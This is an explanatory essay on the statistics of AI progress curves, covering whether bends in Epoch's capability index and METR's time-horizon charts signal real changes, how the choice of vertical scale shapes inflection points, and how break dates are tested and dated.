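# Whether a bend in a fitted AI growth curve marks a real change in the growth process

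## The curves in question and the claims made about their bends

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually start by plotting a measurement of each new model against its release date and fitting a line or curve to the points. They use the fit to estimate the rate of progress and, where the points seem to bend, the date when that rate changed. People now cite these dates in arguments about how soon AI systems might do the work of AI researchers and when companies and governments should act.

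One of these dates is 8 April 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, fits two joined straight lines to the best scores on the institute's index of general capability. The lines fit best when they meet on that day, with a slope of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The index offers no obvious explanation for a change on that date. OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4 Turbo model the next day, but it scored less than a point above Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from February. Epoch AI connects the speed-up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, but OpenAI didn't release the first of those, o1-preview, until September. The April date may be an imprecise estimate of when that change, or some other one, took place. It may also be just the point where two straight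 lines meet when fitted to a gradual curve.

### What the three series measure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It measures an input to progress. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it. For language models, they commonly multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training, and then by six. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, Epoch AI assumes about 10.7 billion tokens and twenty passes over them, which gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number of passes is a guess, since published accounts range from 12 to 100. For other models, Epoch AI multiplies chip-hours by the chip's speed and an assumed rate of use. For Claude 3 Opus, its notes contain only a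 figure inferred from benchmark scores, so that figure can't be used to test whether compute explains the scores. The largest estimate in the table, which runs to late 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, about 24 times the figure for GPT-4.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures results. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, is informative only for a while: weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. In a project with researchers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI therefore stitched about forty benchmarks together. The method gives each model one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is then an S-shaped function of the gap between capability and difficulty,

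score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. A statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Only differences between numbers matter in this formula, so the scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the slope of a trend on this scale has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. That holds only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability* disputes that assumption by comparing the scale to IQ, where the size of the intervals also comes from modelling assumptions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released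 on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The time horizon expresses results in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone. Most systems finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

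On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the longest tasks take people about 30 hours and the model solved some of the hardest, so there are few failures from which to estimate an upper bound. An explainer by Globaia puts the longest horizon on the chart in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, past the 16 hours beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's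 update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

Trend fits on the ECI and the time horizon usually include only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier release. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored 149.97 on the ECI in November 2025 but does not count, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 six days before. Of the 149 models behind the April 2024 date, 17 were at the frontier, so a bend in such a series rests on relatively few points.

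### Exponential growth, the logarithmic axis and least squares

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time *T* is the stretch in which it doubles. If it starts at *A*, its value after time *t* is

y = A × 2^(t/T), and hence log₂ y = log₂ A + t/T.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope 1/T, which is what a logarithmic axis shows. Such an axis spaces values by their ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A straight line on it means a constant growth rate, or the same proportional increase in each unit of time. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by log₂ of the yearly growth factor. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year, which means they double about every nine months.

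The table follows an invented time horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months, on a chart ten centimetres tall.

| Month | Horizon (minutes) | Height on a linear axis, 0 to 240 (cm) | Height on a logarithmic axis, 15 to 240 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 60 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 120 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 240 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

On the linear axis, the last six months take up half the height of the chart, and most people would say that growth took off in the second year. On the logarithmic axis, the same points climb in equal steps because the growth rate never changed.

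The ECI needs no logarithm, because equal gains in points already behave somewhat like equal multiples. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. In an analysis of data to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would double about every four months, the same figure Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot.

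Analysts mostly fit the line by least squares. They choose the intercept *a* and slope *b* that minimise Σ(yᵢ − a − b tᵢ)², the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Epoch AI's 14-point line for thirteen reasoning models passes 0.7 points above o1-mini, 1.7 points below o1, and within a tenth of a point of GPT-5. After squaring, o1 adds about 2.7 to the total and GPT-5 adds almost nothing. A few points far from the line can therefore strongly affect the slope, especially when they lie near either end of the data.

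Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of time horizons before fitting. A miss by a factor of two therefore counts the same at five minutes as at five hours, whereas a fit in plain minutes would depend almost entirely on the newest models. The fit is also unweighted, so a horizon with an interval from 5 to 66 hours has as much influence as one that METR has estimated to within a few minutes.

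Taking logarithms also means that if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but its slope, and so the doubling time, stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and METR's published data cannot rule out one such error that ErnestScribbler identifies, because stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks.

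### The curve and the growth process

Least squares returns a best line for any set of points, whatever produced them, so a fitted curve has to be distinguished from the growth process. The growth process is the compute, data, methods and research work that produce the increase. The curve is a formula someone fitted to the results, on a scale someone chose. A change in the process will often show in the curve, but the curve can also bend when the process hasn't changed.

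Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty nearly does rise this way over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved at a steady pace would move through this flat stretch quickly and then appear to slow down. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December 2024, so some of the steep growth between them may be due to the small differences in difficulty among tasks of these lengths. The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth, from about 40 minutes to 12 hours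 by February 2026 on Lee's figures, because those horizons are all above it.

A sound curve can also describe something narrower than its readers suppose. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of its own research work, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By that estimate, they succeeded half the time on tasks of a few hours, months after METR's chart had passed 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that the horizon charts mislead badly about current capabilities. The difference in level is weak support for that conclusion, since METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam's comparison of slopes is more troubling. He argues that the horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would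 predict. If that holds up, a bend in the benchmark series need not correspond to one in real work.

People who cite a bend may therefore mean one of two things. The first is that something in the growth process changed at about that time. The forum post *METR time horizons* reads the data this way. It estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and it expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This reading could be proved wrong, because a named cause implies something about when the bend should reverse. Epoch AI relies on the same reading when it proposes using acceleration in its capability scores as an early warning that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In its simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of the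 pace within two to three months.

Or they may treat the bend as a convenient summary of the data. Two joined lines, described by four numbers, fit the seventeen points more closely than a single line does. Nothing in particular need have happened at the date where the lines join, because a process that sped up gradually over three years would also produce a join. The date is then useful but approximate.

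The newest ECI score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, is about six points above Epoch AI's September trend line extended to the model's release date, or about five months ahead of trend. That is near the top of the fit's 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model, though Epoch AI has since revised its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average. It is just one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues say, and the scores alone may not show whether it marks the start of a steeper trend, a single jump, or ordinary scatter.

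Forecasts can differ by years depending on how one reads a bend. From a horizon of 12 hours, a working month of 160 hours is about 26 months away if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 15 if it doubles every four. The same problem is more urgent for safety thresholds that companies state as rates of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's November 2026 estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as judging that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

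## Inflection points, kinks, knees and jumps, and how they depend on the vertical scale

In business and journalism, "inflection point" usually means the moment when progress takes off. In mathematics, it means a point where a smooth curve's second derivative changes sign, so that its slope stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. On the S-shaped curves that forecasters often fit to AI progress, the slope rises first, so the inflection point is where it starts to fall. One such curve, fitted to METR's time horizons, has its inflection point in June 2025, and it would be a mistake to read that as a take-off date.

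People also use "inflection point" for three other features of a chart. A kink is a point where the slope changes abruptly but the level does not, like the join between Epoch AI's two lines on 8 April 2024. A jump is a sudden change in level, with or without a change in slope. If a new model delivered a year of ordinary progress at once and its successors then improved at the old pace, the chart would show a jump but no lasting change in slope. A knee is the apparent corner on a smooth curve, where a long flat stretch seems to turn into a steep climb. Some of these features disappear when someone redraws the chart on another vertical scale.

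### An exponential has no knee

Write an exponential as y = A e^(kt). Its slope is ky and its second derivative is k²y. Both are positive at every date, so the curve has no inflection point and no kink. It also has the same shape everywhere, because

A e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × A e^(kt).

Shifting an exponential curve in time by *s* multiplies every height by the same constant, so dates on the curve differ only in level.

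Readers may still see a corner in a steady exponential plotted on a linear axis. If the corner is defined as the point where the drawn line turns most sharply, it falls where the line has a slope of 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees. Its date therefore depends on how many centimetres represent a month and how many represent a minute. For the invented horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months, a chart ten centimetres square covering two years puts the corner at month 12. If the same square covers four years, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the corner moves to month 30 and the first two years take up only the bottom six millimetres. Drawing the two-year chart twice as tall moves the corner to month 6.

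The knee that AI is said to have reached on an exponential curve is therefore a product of the chart's axis limits. Someone who plots the latest two years of this horizon every January, with the newest value at the top, will see the knee one year back each time.

### The logistic curve on three scales

A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling *L*:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

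Here *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and t₀ fixes the curve's position in time. Differentiating once gives the slope, and differentiating again gives the rate at which the slope changes:

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

d²y/dt² = k² y (1 − y/L)(1 − 2y/L).

Since *y* lies between 0 and *L*, only the last factor can change sign, and it does so at *y* = *L*/2. At *t* = *t*₀ the exponential term equals 1, so *y* = *L*/2. The inflection point is therefore at *t*₀, halfway to the ceiling, where the slope reaches its maximum of *kL*/4.

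On a logarithmic axis, the slope is the growth rate, the slope in ordinary units divided by the current level:

d(ln y)/dt = k (1 − y/L).

A logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start. The rate's derivative, −k² (y/L)(1 − y/L), is negative at every date, so on a log scale the curve bends downward throughout and has no inflection point. The table shows this for an invented horizon that doubles every six months at first and has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes.

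| Months from t₀ | Horizon (minutes) | Gain per month (minutes) | Growth rate, share of its initial value | Doubling time at that growth rate (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 59 | 6.4 | 94% | 6.4 |
| −12 | 200 | 18.5 | 80% | 7.5 |
| −6 | 333 | 25.7 | 67% | 9 |
| 0 | 500 | 28.9 | 50% | 12 |
| 6 | 667 | 25.7 | 33% | 18 |
| 12 | 800 | 18.5 | 20% | 30 |

A year before t₀, the horizon is gaining more minutes each month than ever, but its percentage growth rate has already dropped by a fifth. Analysts could therefore correctly report either an acceleration or a slowdown from the same numbers.

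If the logistic law holds, t₀ has the same meaning on either axis. It is the date by which the growth rate has fallen to half its initial value and the doubling time has therefore doubled. It is not the date when growth began to slow, because a logistic curve has no such date. The inflection is at half the ceiling *L*, so anyone who misjudges *L* will usually misplace t₀ as well.

There is a third scale on which the curve has no bend at all. Dividing the distance already covered by the distance still to go, and taking the logarithm, gives

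ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀),

which is a straight line. The ECI uses essentially this scale, since its scoring formula is a logistic curve. Suppose capability starts at zero and rises steadily by *c* points a year. On a benchmark with difficulty *D* and steepness *a*, the score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ac(t − D/c))),

a logistic curve in time whose inflection is at t₀ = D/c. That is simply the date when models reach difficulty *D*, which depends on the questions the test's designers put in. A harder test of the same skill would have a later inflection point although nothing about the growth process had changed.

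Steady progress in AI would produce a flattening curve on a benchmark scored in percentages as scores approached 100%. The flattening therefore doesn't support the claim in the Substack post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* that, if the scores are taken at face value, AI itself is improving more slowly. The post is right that an exponential can't describe such scores for long and that an S-curve fits them better. It criticizes the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, fitted to four benchmarks of this kind. His curve for GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days, stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, and would have passed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions where scores had climbed from about 12% to 94%, his curve ran above the scores of each of the latest eight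 models.

### What survives a change of scale

The logarithm is one case of a general rule. Let *g* be any smooth, strictly increasing function, and plot z = g(y) in place of *y*. By the chain rule,

dz/dt = g′(y) · dy/dt

d²z/dt² = g′(y) · d²y/dt² + g″(y) · (dy/dt)².

At an inflection point of *y*, the first term of the second line is zero. The other term remains unless *g* has no curvature at that level or *y* is flat there. Stretching the axis evenly or moving its zero therefore leaves an inflection point where it was, but stretching some parts of the axis more than others will generally move or remove it, and can also create new ones. Any smooth curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line on some scale, and a further change of scale can then bend it in any way.

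A kink is more robust to a change of vertical scale. Suppose the slope is s₁ just before the break date and s₂ just after it. Rescaling by g changes the slopes to g′(y)·s₁ and g′(y)·s₂. The multiplier is the same for both because the level doesn't change at the break, so the ratio s₂/s₁ stays the same. If the multiplier were zero, both slopes would be zero and the kink would vanish. Real benchmarks come close to this case near 0% and 100%, where even a large change in the pace of progress hardly affects the score.

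A jump also remains a jump when the vertical scale changes, but its size depends on the scale. Increases from 60 to 120 minutes and from 600 to 660 minutes are the same size on a linear scale, but on a log scale the first is one doubling and the second is about a seventh of a doubling.

The guarantee for kinks holds only at the break date. Suppose a horizon has been doubling every seven months and, on reaching 60 minutes, starts to double every four. On a logarithmic axis, the slope after the break is 1.75 times the slope before it over any stretch, but in minutes the ratio depends on how long a stretch one averages over. The last column shows the same calculation for a horizon that doubles every six months throughout and so has no kink.

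| Stretch averaged on each side of the date | Doubling time falls from 7 to 4 months: ratio on a logarithmic axis | Same horizon: ratio in minutes | Doubling time stays at 6 months: ratio in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (slopes at the date itself) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 1.75 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.75 | 10.1 | 4.0 |

Someone who worked in minutes and averaged over a year on each side would report a tenfold speed-up for the horizon with the kink and a fourfold speed-up for the horizon whose growth rate never changed.

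With perfect data, this would be easy to avoid, because one could zoom in on the date until the ratio settled at 1.75. Real measurements are scattered and sparse. Epoch AI had 17 frontier models for its April 2024 date, spread over about three years, so the few weeks on either side of a candidate date may contain no model at all. To get a usable slope, an analyst has to average over many months, which mixes the curvature that comes from the scale with any real change. Estimates of a kink are therefore only partly independent of the vertical scale, even though a kink in an exact curve is fully independent of it.

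### Whether AI capability has a natural vertical axis

How much this matters depends on how freely one can choose the scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the forum post that compares the ECI to IQ, Gregory Lewis argues that the choice is very free for AI capability. Judging whether one gain is bigger than another requires an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a gain of ten percentage points may reflect a slight improvement or a huge one, depending on which tasks the designers included. Without a way to compare the sizes of gains, nobody can tell whether they are getting larger.

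The ECI and the time horizon illustrate the problem. The best ECI scores climb in a fairly straight line (or two), which looks like steady improvement, while the time horizon in minutes shoots upward. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI's method, connected the two measures. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The result was

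time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with *C* in the paper's original units, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Taken in minutes, the formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, not far from METR's own figures. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, and the formula turns that steady gain into a horizon that multiplies by 7.6 every year. To a good approximation, the straight line and the exponential are one picture drawn twice. Nothing in the scores themselves can show which version has the true shape.

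Exponential growth in the time horizon may not mean that capability is growing exponentially. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. He suggests that the exponential may come from how human completion times grow with difficulty. When a task gets one step harder for a person, the time it takes tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount, so an AI that improved in even steps of difficulty would show an exponentially growing horizon. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability.

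According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the S-shaped formula that turns scores into capabilities. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that the two versions fit the data about equally well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868). He considers this a minor problem because the broad picture would stay much the same. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data would still determine the models' order but not the distances between them.

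The distances between models on the index do not match people's impressions well, which is a rough check on them. The method made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the gap seem smaller, or that sparse data made the scores of older models unreliable. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the intervals are artefacts of the modelling. Impressions are weak evidence about a measurement, but they are relevant here because Epoch AI itself proposes impressiveness as the standard for the scale.

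The argument is strongest against claims about curvature and inflection points, and weaker against claims about kinks. If the horizon is a smooth function of the ECI, a real kink in one will appear in the other on the same date and with the same slope ratio, so switching between the two measures can't remove it. Lewis answers that the scale itself may have a kink. Both measures join easier tests to harder ones, and if the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models reach them. He suspects this happened in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

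The best reply to *General capability* is that some vertical axes have units that are meaningful without any theory of capability. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend regulating AI through compute, partly because compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Many compute figures are estimates, but the unit is well defined. Twice as many operations is twice as much arithmetic, whatever the model uses it for. Money also has a meaningful unit, and so, in part, does the time horizon, since an employer pays about twice as much for two hours of skilled work as for one. A fourfold yearly growth rate in compute is therefore a fact about the world, as is a kink in that growth.

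Lewis accepts some of this and recommends economic indicators as the least bad summary of AI progress. He objects that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work, so the hours on METR's axis don't convert directly into economic value. But a meaningful unit doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate either. One reader of the post remarked that Anthropic's revenue, if extrapolated, would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

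The choice of vertical scale matters less for questions asked in the same units as the axis. If the question is when the time horizon will reach a working month, changing the scale moves the curve and the threshold together and leaves the crossing date the same. The scale still affects the forecast indirectly, because a forecaster who extends a straight line has to choose the scale on which the trend is straight. Whether AI capability in general has sped up is a harder question to answer this way, because general capability has no unit of its own. An answer in hours or operations needs a further argument that those units track what the questioner cares about.

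### Emergent abilities, a case where scoring made the jump

Researchers had a similar dispute over how language models change as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of adding numbers with several digits. GPT-3 models with between 100 million and 13 billion parameters did about as well as chance, and performance jumped above that size. The horizontal axis here is model size, not time, but the same question arises about the vertical scale.

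A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives credit for a sum only when every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.2 through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1, the score goes from 0.03% through 1%, 8% and 33% to 100%, so a chart of the scores is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how much of each answer was right, the ability to add improved gradually and predictably with model size.

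Raising *p* to the fifth power is a smooth change of scale, so it can't create a true jump or kink, but it does create a steep stretch that looks like a jump when only a few model sizes are plotted. Pass-or-fail scoring can create a true jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that improves smoothly while the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold. If the hidden score has no randomness, the recorded result goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. This scale is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the rule that a change of scale preserves kinks and jumps no longer applies. Before claiming emergence, the book recommends using a continuous score where possible, allowing for task difficulty, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

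Later work supported part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested models at intermediate points in their training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics: the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. On all three, performance began to improve markedly only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain value. If the bend came only from the scoring, the continuous metrics should have smoothed it out.

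*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes another kind of sharpness that remains under continuous metrics. When researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups, even though the average over many runs rises gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that accuracy thresholds can create false jumps, but reports discontinuous behaviour in small models even with continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument accounts for many of the jumps reported by 2022, but they allowed that some genuine discontinuities might exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

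## How a break date is estimated and how far it can be trusted

Once an analyst has settled on a vertical scale, finding a kink is a matter of computation. The usual method is segmented regression, which fits straight lines that join and searches for the date where they should do so. With one break the formula is

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the break date. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is *b*. Afterwards the slope is *b* + *d*, and the lines meet at τ because the last term grows from zero.

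For any given τ, least squares yields *a*, *b* and *d* in one step. It has no such shortcut for τ itself, so the computer works through the dates one at a time:

1. List the candidate dates, leaving out the first and last 10 or 15% of the series, where one of the lines would rest on very few points.
2. At each candidate, fit the joined lines and add up the squared distances between the points and the lines.
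3. Keep the candidate with the smallest sum.
4. Compare that sum with the one for a single straight line.

The joined lines can never do worse than the single line, because setting *d* to zero gives the single line back. A closer fit therefore means little until one has allowed for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a penalty for every quantity the fit has to estimate. For *N* points with normally distributed errors it is, apart from a constant,

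BIC = N ln(SSE/N) + p ln N,

where SSE is the sum of squared errors and *p* is the number of estimated quantities. The model with the lower value wins. A single line has three such quantities (intercept, slope and the size of the scatter), and the joined lines have five. With 17 points, the number of frontier models behind the April 2024 date, the two extra quantities cost 2 ln 17, or about 5.7. The joined lines then win only if they cut the squared error by at least 28%.

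### Why a searched date defeats the ordinary test

If the date had been chosen in advance, perhaps because a company changed its training method that month, an ordinary significance test would be enough. The analyst would divide *d* by its standard error and, at the usual 5% level, accept a change of slope if the ratio was above about 2 or below about −2.

The usual critical values for this test don't apply when the break date is found by a search. If there is no break, *d* is zero and τ drops out of the formula, so every date gives the same straight line. The standard theory of such tests assumes a true date that the estimate approaches, but without a break there isn't one. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after R. B. Davies.

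The search also picks out whichever date makes random scatter look most like a bend. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, measured this effect with 5,000 simulated temperature records. Each warmed at a steady 0.20 °C per decade from 1971 to 2025, with year-to-year noise like that of the real record. For each one, he tried all 36 dividing years from 1980 to 2015, kept the year with the biggest contrast between the trends before and after, and applied the standard test. A recent paper by Jin and Pu had done the same with real temperatures. Between 22% and 34% of the simulated records showed a "significant" acceleration, depending on how he compared the trends, when the rate should be 5% at most. In one simulated record, the warming rate seemed to rise from 0.19 to 0.36 °C per decade in 2012.

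Thirty-six unrelated tests would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The rate in the simulation is lower mainly because neighbouring dividing years share almost all their data. Part of the simulated rate comes from a separate fault in Jin and Pu's method, which doesn't require the two lines to meet. In the real record, their later line starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes the later line steeper.

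### Corrected tests and intervals for the date

Economists faced this problem long before AI forecasters did, because they wanted to know when productivity growth had changed. Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) reviews fifteen years of work on testing for breaks at unknown dates and estimating those dates, and illustrates the methods with US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. That series has 650 monthly growth rates, from March 1947 to April 2001 (Quantargo, *US Labor Productivity*), which is far more than any AI series has.

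Donald Andrews published the standard test in 1993. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, explains it to students of forecasting. At each candidate date one computes

F(τ) = [(SSE₀ − SSE(τ)) / k] / [SSE(τ) / (N − m)],

where SSE₀ is the squared error without a break, *k* is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and *m* is the number of coefficients in all. One then takes the largest *F* and compares it with critical values worked out for a maximum, which are much higher than the ordinary ones.

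Hansen's example is an equation for forecasting US GDP, fitted to about 200 quarterly observations from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic (a close relative of *F*) was 27. If he had fixed the break date in advance, the probability of a value that large without a break would have been about 0.0003. Andrews's critical values raise it to 0.008, which would still be convincing if the test didn't find too many breaks in small samples like this one. When Hansen simulated data without a break and repeated the whole search on each simulated data set, the probability rose to 0.106.

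Simulation is also the safer choice for growth curves. Andrews derived his critical values for explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, but in a growth curve the explanatory variable is the calendar date, which only goes up. An analyst can fit a single line to the real data, use it to generate thousands of artificial series with the same dates and kind of scatter, and run the break search on each one. A break in the real series is significant at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds the statistics from 95% of the artificial series.

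A series may have several breaks. If it has two and the analyst fits only one, the least-squares estimate will tend to fall near one of them and give no sign of the other. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed tests for several breaks and a fast way to find the best set of dates without trying every combination.

Even a real break may be hard to date. Hansen recommends plotting the squared error against the candidate date. If the plot shows a shallow trough rather than a sharp V, many dates fit nearly as well as the best one. His GDP equation gave a shallow trough, with its lowest point at the end of 1980. Bai's method gave a 90% interval for the break date of 1979 to 1982. A more cautious method by Elliott and Müller gave 1981 to 2011, which doesn't contain the estimate. The two methods disagree less about the fall in GDP volatility, a much stronger break that Hansen dates to 1983. For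 that break, Bai's interval is half a year long and Elliott and Müller's is thirteen years.

For a kink, there is a rough formula. If one fits the lines on either side separately, the break date is where they cross, and

standard error of the date ≈ standard error of the vertical gap between the lines ÷ change in slope.

With eight evenly spaced points on each side, the standard error of the gap is about equal to the scatter of the points around their lines. If the slopes are 8 and 15 points a year, as in the April 2024 fit, and the scatter is one point, dividing by the slope difference of 7 gives the date a standard error of a seventh of a year, or about seven weeks. The 95% interval then extends more than three months to either side. This is a best case because it assumes independent errors and a real kink. A published date that names the day is far more precise than this uncertainty justifies.

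### The recent surge in global warming

In the dispute over whether global warming has sped up, a visible bend failed a proper test. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched for changes of trend in four temperature records running to 2023. When they fitted trend lines that had to join, they found one change in each record, between 1967 and 1973, and none later.

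In the HadCRUT record, the strongest bend after 1970 comes in 2012. Temperatures rose by 0.019 °C a year before it and 0.029 °C a year after it, a visible increase of 53%. The difference between the slopes is 1.53 times its standard error. If the date had been fixed in advance, the bend would have needed a ratio of 2.01 to be significant. To allow for the search over dates, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 records of steady warming, and the largest ratio exceeded 3.11 in only 5% of them. The BIC would have been slightly more lenient, since its penalty corresponds to a ratio of about 2.85 when errors are independent. To reach 3.11, the later slope would have had to be about twice the earlier one.

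Saying that a change is not detectable is a much weaker claim than saying that it is absent. The same team calculated that a 35% change in the warming rate around 2010 wouldn't become detectable until about 2035. Forecasters usually care most about breaks near the end of a series, which are also the hardest to find.

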